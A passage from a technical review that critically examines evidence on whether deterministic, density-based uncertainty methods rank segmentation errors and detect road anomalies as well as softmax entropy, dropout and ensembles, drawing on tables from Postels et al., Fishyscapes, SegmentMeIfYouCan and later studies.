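DDU and MIR rank errors clearly worse than softmax entropy on both test sets. This is the paper's main finding about segmentation, and the table supports it.

The table does not support some of the other claims in the text. The paper repeatedly states that SNGP consistently outperforms softmax entropy, but on CARLA-C it is slightly worse on both measures (0.853 against 0.854, and 0.813 against 0.818). The table does not report the variation between training runs, and the paper gives the number of runs as five in one place and three in another, so it is safest to treat the two methods as tied on this dataset. Monte Carlo dropout also falls below softmax entropy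 on CARLA-C, by 0.011 in AUROC and 0.088 in rAULC, and no method has a higher rAULC there than softmax entropy.

The paper also concludes that DUMs are considerably worse calibrated than "scalable Bayesian methods", meaning dropout and ensembles. In segmentation, this is true of DDU and MIR but not of SNGP. SNGP has a slightly higher rAULC than the ensemble on both test sets, and on CARLA-C it beats dropout on both measures.

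### Does the deficit grow with the task?

Subtracting the AUROC of softmax entropy from that of each method gives a rough test of the scaling explanation.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | +0.084 | +0.056 | +0.031 | −0.011 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.068 | +0.062 | +0.020 | +0.009 |
| SNGP | +0.051 | +0.026 | +0.018 | −0.001 |
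| MIR | +0.008 | −0.036 | −0.086 | −0.110 |
| DDU | −0.109 | −0.127 | −0.084 | −0.387 |

MIR falls further behind at each step, as the scaling explanation predicts. But dropout and ensembles, which are not DUMs, also lose their lead over softmax entropy. Softmax entropy therefore seems to be a stronger baseline in segmentation than in classification. One likely reason is that many segmentation errors lie along object edges, where the model splits probability between the classes on either side.

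Comparing MIR with the ensemble instead removes some of this effect. MIR's deficit is then 0.060 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.098 on CIFAR-100-C, 0.106 on Cityscapes-C and 0.119 on CARLA-C. Most of this growth occurs between the two CIFAR datasets, which test classification rather than segmentation. SNGP's deficit against the ensemble does not grow.

This is only mild evidence that MIR gets worse on harder tasks, because the four test sets differ in many ways besides size and Postels and colleagues also simplified MIR's decoder for segmentation. DDU's deficit shows no steady trend. It is similar on the first three test sets and more than quadruples on the fourth.

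### How a score can do worse than chance

On CARLA-C, DDU ranks errors slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.467 and an rAULC of −0.038. The paper doesn't explain this result, but a remark in its appendix suggests a possible cause. With the sun 5 degrees below the horizon, the networks tend to label the entire sky as building, which can add tens of thousands of errors per image. DDU might assign these errors low uncertainty if the dark sky has features that were common in training. If DDU ranked them with an AUROC of only 0.1 and ranked all other errors as well as it did on Cityscapes-C, they would need to make up about 42% of the errors to bring the overall AUROC down to 0.467. This explanation is a guess, since the appendix shows uncertainty maps for softmax, dropout, SNGP and MIR but not for DDU.

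Those maps seem to contradict the table. Postels and colleagues comment that the softmax network is the most confident about the sky it misclassifies, and that DUMs and dropout recognize wrong predictions better under severe shift. In the table, softmax entropy scores well above MIR. But the maps come from a single scene at the most extreme sun position, and they were each rescaled by their own mean and standard deviation. The colours therefore show which pixels are uncertain relative to the rest of the same image, while AUROC also compares pixels from different images.

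DDU's result on CARLA-C is weak evidence by itself. The appendix gives training settings for the other segmentation methods but none for DDU, and DDU's results on CIFAR-10 already suggested a faulty implementation.

### What mIoU can and cannot show

Postels and colleagues reject the scaling explanation partly because DUMs have "strong predictive performance" in segmentation. The DUMs do perform about as well as the paper's own softmax network. The largest loss in mIoU is 0.014, for DDU on CARLA, and SNGP improves slightly on both datasets.

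The 2022 study's mIoU of 0.50 is low compared with other work, so "strong" is an overstatement. Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, trained a standard segmentation network, DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101, and reached an mIoU of 0.741 on Cityscapes. They used a larger network and images with about twice as many pixels, so some difference is expected, but not enough to make 0.50 a good result. When they tested their network on BDD, a set of American driving images with more varied weather and light, its mIoU fell to 0.428, only somewhat below what the networks in the 2022 study reached on familiar streets.

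A weak network could make density look worse than it is. In the earlier one-feature example, density ranked errors well when the classes were far apart and badly when they overlapped. A network with an mIoU of 0.50 probably separates its classes less cleanly than one with 0.74.

The more basic problem is that mIoU does not test the uncertainty scores. On CARLA, DDU has an mIoU close to that of softmax, but its uncertainty score ranks errors worse than chance. The premise is more plausible for SNGP, whose Gaussian process layer produces the class predictions, but SNGP isn't one of the methods whose poor ranking needs explaining.

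The densities also seem to have needed changes to scale up. For MIR, Postels and colleagues used principal component analysis to compress the 1,024 features to 32, keeping the directions in which the training features vary most. This makes the fit far easier, because a full covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries for 1,024 features but only 528 for 32. However, a pixel whose features are unusual only in the discarded directions then looks ordinary. The reduction may also discard directions that have nothing to do with the class, which would help the ranking. Postels and colleagues didn't test which effect is larger.

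The paper gives the size of the mixture as both 20 and 10, and the difference also matters. Twenty components would allow one for each class. With 10, some components have to cover several classes, so a pixel halfway between two of those classes could have a high density even though its label is uncertain. Poor results with 10 components might be due to the simplifications that segmentation required, which is a version of the scaling explanation.

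### DDU on Pascal VOC

Mukhoti and colleagues, who developed DDU, had obtained the opposite result a year earlier. They applied DDU to Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, using DeepLab-v3+ with a ResNet-101. At most thresholds, DDU outperformed softmax entropy, five passes of Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of three networks.

Softmax and DDU both have an mIoU of 78.53%, apparently because they use the same network. This makes the comparison cleaner than the 2022 comparison, where the two methods used separate networks with different errors.

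Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether one density model can serve all locations in an image, which the 2022 study also assumes. They took pairs of distant pixels and computed the average features of each class at each pixel. Averages for the same class were much closer together than averages for different classes, so a separate model for each location seems unnecessary.

Their measures require a threshold that divides pixels into certain and uncertain. Let $n_{ac}$ and $n_{au}$ be the numbers of accurate pixels that are certain and uncertain, and $n_{ic}$ and $n_{iu}$ the same for inaccurate pixels. The measures are

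$$p(\text{accurate} \mid \text{certain}) = \frac{n_{ac}}{n_{ac} + n_{ic}}, \qquad p(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{inaccurate}) = \frac{n_{iu}}{n_{ic} + n_{iu}},$$

$$\text{PAvPU} = \frac{n_{ac} + n_{iu}}{n_{ac} + n_{au} + n_{ic} + n_{iu}}.$$

PAvPU is the share of pixels that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain.

| Pixels marked uncertain | Accurate, given certain | Uncertain, given inaccurate | PAvPU |
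|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 20, of which 6 are wrong | 0.950 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 20, of which 8 are wrong | 0.975 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

When two methods mark the same number of pixels as uncertain, the one that catches more errors does better on all three measures. The comparison is harder to interpret if the numbers differ. In this example, marking no pixels gives the highest PAvPU, although it catches no errors.

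Entropies and log-densities have different units, so a threshold of 0.5 is meaningless until both scores are converted to a common scale, and the conversion determines how many pixels each method marks as uncertain. Mukhoti and colleagues present their results as curves over thresholds, without a summary figure such as AUROC. Still, DDU's lead on all three measures is fairly reassuring. Marking more pixels usually raises two of the measures, but it lowers the third, PAvPU, unless most of the additional pixels are misclassified, so DDU probably didn't win just by marking more.

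### Reconciling the two results

The Pascal VOC experiment differs in having no distribution shift, which makes its result more surprising. DDU uses softmax entropy to measure ambiguity in familiar inputs, so entropy should have had the advantage on ordinary test photographs.

The way the datasets label object edges may explain some of it. Pascal VOC's annotators marked a thin border around each object as void, and evaluations usually exclude those pixels. If Mukhoti and colleagues did the same, they excluded many of the errors that entropy detects most easily. Cityscapes has no such border, so all the edge errors that entropy detects there count toward its score.

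The density models also differed. Mukhoti and colleagues used the labels to fit one Gaussian per class, while the components in the 2022 study do not necessarily correspond to classes. A better network may also have contributed, since a network that separates its classes well makes fewer errors in dense regions of feature space.

The small size of the baselines is a weaker explanation for DDU's advantage. An ensemble of three models and five dropout passes both give coarse estimates of disagreement, but DDU also beat softmax entropy, which needs only one pass. The Pascal VOC result is therefore a real counterexample, though a loosely measured one, to the claim that density is always a poor guide to errors in realistic segmentation. It provides little evidence of how density behaves under shift.

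### London, the New Forest and the Scottish Highlands

In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) tested error ranking on images of real roads. They trained DeepLabV3+ networks with a small ResNet-18 on Cityscapes and labelled more than 700 test images from London, the New Forest (a rural area in southern England) and the Scottish Highlands. An ordinary network classified 57.1% of pixels correctly in London, 53.8% in the New Forest and 39.4% in Scotland.

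Their DUM fits a Gaussian mixture to the features after training, which matches the description of DDU. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, computed separately for each place, so an uncertainty score doesn't get a higher AUROC just for being higher in harder places.

| Score | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 |
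| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.551 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy of the average | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.620 | 0.605 | 0.607 |
| DUM with a Gaussian mixture | 0.483 | 0.565 | 0.510 |
| Similarity to class prototypes | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.720 |
| The same, after training on unlabelled local images | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |

The DUM's uncertainty score is close to chance everywhere. Williams and colleagues also report the best PAvPU that each method can reach, which they call misclassification detection accuracy. For the DUM, the best threshold in London accepts practically every pixel, and the best one in Scotland rejects practically every pixel. Here too, the uncertainty score is useless even though the predictions are good. The DUM's network labels at least 62.5% of the London pixels correctly, which is more than the ordinary network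 does.

This makes DDU's collapse on CARLA-C more believable, because a separate team using an official implementation saw something similar. However, that team may not have fitted the mixture well. On KITTI, a set of German driving images with the mildest shift in the study, the DUM's AUROC was 0.501, compared with 0.785 for softmax. It is odd for a density to be uninformative on streets so similar to those in the training data. Researchers who propose a new method also have less reason to tune the methods they compare it with.

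Mahalanobis distance gives a fairer comparison, because it used the same network weights as the softmax score. It was worse than softmax in all three places, and also on KITTI and BDD. This shows that, with identical features and predictions, the class probabilities were more informative about errors than the distance to the training data. It does not test the full DDU or MIR method, because the network had no special protection against feature collapse.

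The prototype method represents each class by its average feature vector, called a prototype. It assigns each pixel to the most similar prototype and uses that similarity as its confidence, much as DUQ does with its centroids. Trained only on labelled Cityscapes images, it ranked errors better than softmax in all three places, although the two AUROCs are not strictly comparable because the two classifiers make partly different errors. A distance in feature space can therefore rank errors well when it also determines the predicted class. This result fits the distinction between scores from class outputs and scores from feature density better than it fits a general objection to feature space.

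### Teaching the features about errors

Williams and colleagues improved the prototype score by training on unlabelled images from the place where they would test it. The procedure has these steps:

1. Make two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and segment both.
2. Treat a pixel as probably right if it gets the same class in both versions, and as probably wrong if it doesn't.
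3. Choose a similarity threshold so that the share of certain pixels equals the share of consistent ones.
4. Train the network to be more consistent on the certain pixels only, which pulls them towards their prototypes and away from the uncertain pixels.

Additional loss terms spread out the features, which otherwise tend to collapse onto a few prototypes. The network needs only one forward pass at test time.

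In Scotland, the AUROC rose from 0.720 to 0.776, and to 0.859 when the network first trained on the London images. The improvement depended on the local images. When Williams and colleagues ran the same procedure on Cityscapes images instead, the AUROC did not improve in any of the three places. Training on local images also helped elsewhere. On WildDash, a collection of driving images from around the world, the network trained on Scottish images scored 0.852, compared with 0.803 for the best of the other methods.

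A model with fixed weights can therefore rank errors well under a large shift in a single pass. The DUMs in the 2022 study didn't have access to such images, so the result doesn't show that they could have done better with their data. It does suggest that they needed training that relates the features to errors.

The experiments also include networks trained on BDD, which is larger and more varied than Cityscapes. The softmax score improved to 0.825 in London, 0.819 in the New Forest and 0.810 in Scotland. Mahalanobis distance got slightly worse, at 0.605, 0.599 and 0.563, and the DUM fell to 0.480, 0.431 and 0.398. The gap between the DUM and softmax grew with better training data, as the scaling explanation predicts. This also fits the estimate explanation, if more varied data improves the class probabilities without making feature density more informative about errors. Cityscapes and BDD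 differ in content as well as size, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

### Changing the density score

Some researchers accepted the criticism of 2022 and looked for a better score within feature space. Singh and Principe (2022), in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS*, cite the finding that DUMs are less reliable than Bayesian methods under shift and in segmentation. Their own single-pass method estimates a density $\psi(z)$ by placing a Gaussian bump on each training feature, then measures how the density curves around the new input:

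$$H(z) = E + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\nabla^2 \psi(z)}{\psi(z)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the bumps and $E$ is a constant. They break this quantity down further into a series of terms and use the index of the largest term as the uncertainty.

In the example with class means of −2 and 2, the density was the same for the guess at 0 and the safe prediction at 3.62. If $\psi$ is the exact density, the ratio $\nabla^2\psi/\psi$ is 3 at $x = 0$ and about 1.6 at $x = 3.62$, so the curvature is correctly higher for the more uncertain prediction. At $x = 5$, however, the ratio is 8, so a safe prediction again appears more uncertain than the guess. Using curvature reduces the confusion between rare inputs and doubtful ones but does not remove it, at least before the curvature is further broken down into terms.

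### Newer segmentation networks

Recent studies of uncertainty in segmentation use stronger networks but often omit density methods. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) tested 39 configurations of Mask2Former, which predicts a set of masks and a class for each mask instead of classifying each pixel. They used three backbones, including the foundation model DINOv2, and trained the networks on either Cityscapes or the simulated driving dataset VIPER. They then tested each network on the other dataset to create a distribution shift.

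The "deterministic baseline" in *U-SEG* is the plain network without repeated predictions, not a DUM with a density or a Gaussian process. Smith and Ferrie compared it with dropout, earlier video frames and test-time augmentation, which repeats the prediction on altered copies of the image. Under shift, the absolute quality of all the estimates dropped sharply. Repeated predictions often improved on the baseline, but the gain varied so much with the dataset, backbone and task that Smith and Ferrie recommend trying the baseline first. DINOv2 brought no clear gain in robustness, although they had trouble training it.

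These results are consistent with the small differences between softmax entropy and the multi-pass methods in the 2022 segmentation study. They don't transfer directly, because Smith and Ferrie ranked whole images by how badly the network had segmented them, while Postels and colleagues ranked pixels. Density might do better at the image level, because a score that detects fog or darkness could pick out the images with the most errors even if it couldn't locate the wrong pixels.

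## Pixel-level anomaly detection

Postels and colleagues also argue that DUMs scale, on the evidence that scores of this type detect strange objects well in street scenes. They cite *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019), whose results support the claim for objects pasted into photographs, but hardly at all for real objects on the road.

### How Fishyscapes measures detection

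Each dataset contains street scenes with objects outside the Cityscapes classes. A good score is higher on the pixels of those objects than on all other pixels.

Fishyscapes Static consists of 1,000 Cityscapes photographs, some with artificial fog, onto which objects cut out from Pascal VOC images, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes, have been pasted. Fishyscapes Web uses cut-outs from the internet and changes every three months so that nobody can tune a method to its objects. Fishyscapes Lost and Found has 275 test photographs of real objects, taken from the older Lost and Found dataset, which was recorded around Stuttgart by day and in clear weather (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer et al., 2023, *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*). The objects are mostly very small, and the housing areas, industrial areas and car parks look different from the streets in Cityscapes.

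The main measure is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that are flagged. AP averages precision over all levels of recall. Suppose five pixels, ordered from the highest score to the lowest, are anomalous, normal, anomalous, normal and normal. Precision is 1 at the first anomalous pixel and 2/3 at the second, so AP is the average of the two, 83%. A random score has an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is 2.5% on Static and 0.3% on Lost and Found.

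The second measure is the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), which is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is just low enough to flag 95% of the anomalous pixels. AP depends mostly on the pixels with the highest scores, while FPR95 depends mostly on the anomalies that are hardest to find.

### Pasted objects and real ones

The density method in Fishyscapes, learned embedding density, starts from a DeepLab-v3+ network trained on Cityscapes and leaves its weights unchanged. A normalizing flow, the kind of density model PostNet also uses, learns the distribution of the network's feature vectors at one layer. A pixel's score is the negative log-density of its features.

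A version with several layers trains one flow per layer. Log-densities from different layers have different scales, so this version subtracts the average training value $\mathcal{L}_l$ at each layer $l$ and takes the minimum:

$$u = \min_l \big( -\log p_l(z_l) - \mathcal{L}_l \big).$$

A pixel therefore counts as anomalous only if its features $z_l$ are unusual at every layer.

The table gives the AP in percent, with the FPR95 on real objects in the last column.

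| Method | Static | Web, March 2019 | Web, June 2019 | Lost and Found | FPR95, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random score | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 95.0 |
| Softmax entropy | 15.4 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 2.9 | 44.8 |
| Bayesian DeepLab (Monte Carlo dropout) | 48.7 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 9.8 | 38.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 44.0 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 3.5 | 30.0 |
| Embedding density, one layer | 40.9 | 61.2 | 30.4 | 3.0 | 32.9 |
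| Embedding density, minimum over layers | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 | 4.3 | 47.2 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 31.3 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 47.4 |

On Static and the March version of Web, the minimum over layers has the highest AP. Between March and June, Blum and colleagues made the pasted objects blend in better, for example by adding motion blur and distance-dependent blur. The AP of embedding density then fell by almost half. Nearest-neighbour density also fell, while softmax entropy and dropout stayed about the same or improved slightly. If the new objects had only been harder to recognize as strange, the AP of all the methods should have fallen, so the density scores probably depended partly on traces of the pasting.

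On real objects, the minimum over layers has an AP of 4.3, compared with 2.9 for softmax entropy, and a slightly worse FPR95. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, fewer than one flagged pixel in 150 would belong to an anomaly. Small objects account for only part of the drop from Static. The AP of embedding density falls from about 25 times chance on Static to 14 times chance on Lost and Found, while that of dropout rises from about 19 times chance to 33.

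Dirichlet DeepLab does far better on real objects. It also needs only one pass and computes its score from the logits rather than from a density of features. But its training uses the unlabelled regions of Cityscapes as stand-ins for anomalies, and its mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes images is 70.5%, compared with 80.3% for the unmodified network.

Blum and colleagues call embedding density a promising direction, but they also call anomaly detection "an unsolved task". Their results do not show that density scores generally work well on realistic images.

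The evidence also comes from a different method. Postels and colleagues measured error ranking for SNGP, DDU and MIR, while embedding density fits a flow to the features of a network that has no protection against feature collapse. Blum and colleagues say they can't tell whether embedding density's failures come from features that don't distinguish the anomalies or from a flow that fits poorly. They also perturbed each input along a gradient before scoring it. This requires a backward pass and a second forward pass, so the version they tested is not strictly a single-pass method.

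Choosing the layer also required examples of anomalies. On the Lost and Found validation images, the AP of a single flow ranged from 0.16 to 2.77 depending on the layer. The layer where the flow performed worst gave the best results for nearest-neighbour density, so no single layer is right for all density scores. A DUM that computes density from one fixed layer could therefore do well or badly just because of which layer was chosen.

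### Anomalies and errors are different targets

Even excellent anomaly detection would be weak evidence of good error ranking. The network has no correct class for an anomalous pixel, so every such pixel is an error. But most errors are on familiar things, such as a strip of pavement labelled as road, and an anomaly benchmark counts those pixels as normal.

Suppose 0.3% of pixels are anomalous, as in Lost and Found, and the network mislabels 5% of the others. A score that flags every error and nothing else would flag about 5.3% of the pixels, of which only about one in 18 is anomalous. Its AP for anomalies would be about 5.7%, below what dropout achieved. A score that flags every anomaly and nothing else would have an AP of 100%, but it would miss 94% of the errors and rank them with an AUROC of only 0.53. (The 5% is made up, but any realistic error rate leads to the same conclusion.)

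Softmax entropy is at a particular disadvantage in anomaly detection. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways a segmentation network can mislabel an unfamiliar object. It may confidently assign the object to a familiar class, such as labeling a bird as a person. It may split the object into patches of several classes. Or it may fail to separate the object from its background, such as labeling boxes on the road as road. Entropy tends to be high only in the second case. It is also high along the edges of familiar objects, where pixels are often misclassified, but flagging those pixels counts as a false alarm in an anomaly test.

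The weak results of softmax entropy on Fishyscapes and the stronger results of density on pasted objects are therefore not evidence of how well either method finds errors.

### Both tasks on the same network

An appendix to *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* does test error detection. Blum and colleagues combined two sets of foggy street photographs with WildDash and 50 images from Mapillary Vistas, a dataset with scenes from many countries. The unmodified network's mIoU on this mixture is 45.5%, so the shift from Cityscapes is severe. The table gives the AP in percent, with errors as the positive class.

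| Score | AP for errors | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Random score | 38.9 | 45.5 |
| Softmax entropy | 68.4 | 45.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 68.0 | 45.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour density, relative to the predicted class | 58.0 | 45.5 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 70.4 | 30.3 |
| Dropout, entropy of the average | 73.8 | 30.3 |

The tests in the appendix did not include learned embedding density, the method behind the claim about anomaly detection, so the paper has no error-ranking result for that method.

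Nearest-neighbour density is surprisingly good at detecting misclassifications. Its AP is within half a point of softmax entropy's on the same network, and therefore on the same errors. The gap is larger on the paper's other measure, max J, at 40.7 against 43.5. Blum and colleagues take this as a hint that scores from features are useful for more than OOD detection. The dropout network's higher AP is harder to interpret, because a less accurate network makes more errors, which raises the AP expected by chance.

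This result counts against the strong form of the estimate explanation. Pooling images from four sources, which probably differ in difficulty, may have helped the density, although DDU and MIR did much worse than softmax entropy on Cityscapes-C, which also pools images of different difficulty. The better network and the use of nearest neighbours instead of a Gaussian mixture may each explain part of the result.

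The paper that introduced MIR contains a similar comparison with a very different outcome. Postels and colleagues used a DeepLab-v3+ network trained on Cityscapes without MIR's reconstruction loss. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to the 256 features just before the logits, separately for each predicted class. Summing over the classes gives the likelihood of the features, the kind of score MIR uses. Applying Bayes' rule to the same kind of mixtures gives class probabilities, whose entropy is a second score. They tested error ranking on the ordinary Cityscapes validation images and anomaly detection on Fishyscapes.

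| Score | AUROC for errors | AP for anomalies, % | FPR95 for anomalies, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.94 | 2.9 | 45 |
| Likelihood of the features | 0.70 | 3.1 | 24 |
| Class entropy from the features | 0.92 | 0.8 | 100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | – | 9.8 | 38 |

On a realistic task, the likelihood roughly halves the false positive rate of softmax entropy for anomaly detection, but it is much worse at ranking errors in the same network.

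The third row suggests that the information about errors is lost when the classes are summed to compute the likelihood. Class entropy from the features ranks errors almost as well as softmax entropy does, so the features contain this information. Summing removes the difference between a pixel that clearly fits one class and a pixel that fits two. This supports the estimate explanation more directly than most of the 2022 results, because the network and its errors are the same for each score. However, the likelihood and class entropy did not use exactly the same mixtures, because Postels and colleagues had to fit those for class entropy more loosely to avoid numerical problems.

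The two experiments disagree about density mainly because they test different conditions, I would guess from the mIoU alone.

The Cityscapes validation images resemble the training images, so many of the errors probably occur at ambiguous pixels with ordinary features, which density cannot identify. In the Fishyscapes mixture, many errors come from fog and unfamiliar places, where unusual features and wrong predictions are more likely to occur together. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the measures and density models also differ.

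### Unfamiliar roads

Because Fishyscapes has little variety in its real scenes, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced two new sets of photographs. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from the web with 26 kinds of strange object, which can appear anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images of obstacles on many kinds of road surface, and only pixels on the road count. The table gives the AP in percent, and the chance level follows from the share of anomalous pixels.

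| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | Original Lost and Found, road only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 14.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | about 0.8 |
| Largest softmax probability | 28.0 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 30.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 | 3.7 | 14.4 | 36.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 20.9 | 32.9 | 55.0 |
| Learned embedding density | 37.5 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 61.7 |
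| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 85.1 | 44.3 | 77.9 |

Embedding density beats the softmax score on three of the four sets but is close to chance on RoadObstacle21. By the most lenient criterion, it found 243 of the 388 obstacles there, compared with 133 for softmax, but it also produced 10,972 false alarms, compared with 1,494 for softmax.

Chan and colleagues attribute this to the change in road surfaces. A road with an unusual surface has unusual features, so density flags it even if the network correctly labels it as road. The one-feature example showed the same weakness, with a rare input that had a safe prediction, and it would hurt error ranking too. The change in road surfaces can't be the whole explanation, because Mahalanobis distance also measures how unusual the features are and does better than softmax on RoadObstacle21. Some of the differences may come from the networks, since the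 benchmark doesn't require methods to share one.

Maximized entropy has the highest AP of the methods in the table on all four sets, although other methods in the benchmark score higher on the two Lost and Found sets. It trains the network to give high softmax entropy on images of other objects. Class outputs can therefore signal anomalies well after training for that purpose, much as the prototype scores of Williams and colleagues came to signal errors after training on local images.

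### Distances between transformer features

Density scores improved greatly once researchers replaced the features. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) stored 100,000 feature vectors from the training images and scored each location in a new image by the average distance from its feature vector to the three nearest stored ones. They compared convolutional networks with transformers, which use attention to relate all parts of an image to one another. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet and were then trained for segmentation in the usual way.

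Their baseline, LogSumExp, is the logarithm of $\sum_k e^{m_k}$, where $m_k$ are the logits. The Dempster–Shafer score that Postels and colleagues used for SNGP depends on the same sum, so it ranks pixels in the same order. The table therefore compares the kind of score SNGP uses, without its Gaussian process, with a distance in feature space. It gives the AP in percent on RoadAnomaly (an earlier version of RoadAnomaly21) and StreetHazards (a simulated dataset).

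| Network | RoadAnomaly, LogSumExp | RoadAnomaly, distance | StreetHazards, LogSumExp | StreetHazards, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 28.6 | 27.8 | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 40.0 | 40.9 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| MiT-B2 (transformer) | 69.6 | 72.6 | 16.1 | 37.3 |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 56.4 | 79.5 | 18.2 | 45.7 |

The distance does worse than the logits on both datasets with a ResNet-50, but better by 23 points on one and 28 on the other with a ViT-S. The scoring method is the same in every row, so the disappointing results of feature-based scores in 2019 may be due more to the features than to the idea of measuring how unusual they are. Galesso and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the transformer's parallel attention heads, and find that dividing the features in a similar way also helps convolutional networks.

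This is better evidence that feature-based scores scale than the benchmark Postels and colleagues cited, though it concerns only anomalies. It also confirms that mIoU is a poor guide to how good a score is. Galesso and colleagues observed that anomaly detection tends to peak before the network has finished learning segmentation, then gets worse as the network becomes overconfident.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

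Published results on the Lost and Found images of Fishyscapes are now far higher than in 2019. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 93.1%, up from 70.6% for RPL, the method it builds on. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raises the AP of an existing method, Mask2Anomaly, from 46.0% to 69.5% on the validation images. The AUROC rises only from 93.6% to 96.0%, which illustrates why it is a poor measure when anomalies are so rare. The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) needs no further training and reaches an AP of 75.0% using text prompts for unfamiliar objects. That paper calls its result the highest of all methods, although *OoDDINO* reports a higher one.

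AP values are hard to compare across papers. The largest softmax probability had an AP of 1.8% on the Fishyscapes test images in 2019, 5.6% on the validation images in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, and 40.3% in the comparison in *OoDDINO*. All three results use the same score, so the differences must come from the network and the choice of images. A method's AP is therefore of little use for judging its score without a baseline that uses the same network and images.

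The closest current relative of the DUMs is PixOOD, which ranked first on the original Lost and Found benchmark when de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, adapted it for cars and trains. It uses DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of images, and keeps its weights fixed. The method computes a score for each small patch of the image as follows:

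1. A small network turns the patch's features $z$ into a logit $f_c(z)$ for each class $c$.
2. The method finds the distance $d_c(z)$ to the nearest of 1,000 stored prototypes of that class.
3. It compares the pair $(f_c, d_c)$ with the pairs that training patches of the class produce, and computes the share $F_c$ of those patches that fit the class no better.
4. The anomaly score is $1 - \max_c F_c$, so it is high only if the patch fits no class well.

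PixOOD combines a class output with a distance in feature space, while DDU and MIR use only the density. An ambiguous patch might fit each of its possible classes poorly, and then the score would also respond to some errors. De Martino and colleagues measured detection, speed and energy use, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Although the method needs only a single pass, the original software processed just 4.26 images per second on a computer suitable for a vehicle, even with the smallest version of DINOv2. It was slow mainly because it computed the scores on the CPU. De Martino and colleagues moved that step to the GPU and compiled the whole system for it, which raised the speed to as much as 75 images per second.

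The standard test on Lost and Found evaluates only the road region. Average precision (AP) fell sharply when the evaluation included the whole image.

| Pretrained network | AP, road region | FPR95, road region | AP, whole image | FPR95, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.5 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 70.5 |
| DINOv3 | 78.9 | 14.6 | 0.31 | 62.1 |

Anomalous pixels make up about 0.12% of the images, so an AP of 0.20% is less than twice the chance level. The labels may partly explain this low score. De Martino and colleagues describe them as complete, but Blum and colleagues found that the original dataset labels only the obstacles and a rough outline of the road, and they added labels for the rest of the scene. Without those added labels, a strange object beside the road counts as normal, and correctly flagging it counts as a false alarm. Testing PixOOD on the whole image with the Fishyscapes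 labels, which exclude such objects, would show how much of the collapse is due to the labels.

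## Experiments that change the backbone, the training or the dataset size

Galesso and colleagues found that distances in feature space detect unfamiliar objects much better when the features come from a transformer. Better features might also improve error ranking, which can be tested by keeping the uncertainty method fixed and changing one part of the network or its training. Because a better network tends to improve every score, the method should be compared with softmax entropy on the same network. If the scaling explanation is right, the gap between the two should widen on larger tasks, while the estimate explanation predicts that it persists however good the network is.

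### Encoder, head and prior

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) divides a DUM into three parts. The encoder turns an image into features. The uncertainty head turns the features into a prediction and an uncertainty score. The prior is the assumption built into the method before it has any evidence, for example that all classes are equally probable.

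They tested NatPN, whose head uses a normalizing flow, and DUE, whose head is a Gaussian process. By default, they pretrained the encoder as an ordinary classifier, then attached the head and trained both together. They averaged the results over five runs.

The study partly responds to Postels and colleagues by arguing that careful design can improve the calibration of DUMs. But it measures calibration by the Brier score, does not test error ranking and has no ordinary softmax network as a baseline. The nearest substitute for that baseline is the entropy of NatPN's final class probabilities, which one can compare with NatPN's density on the same network.

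### Training the head

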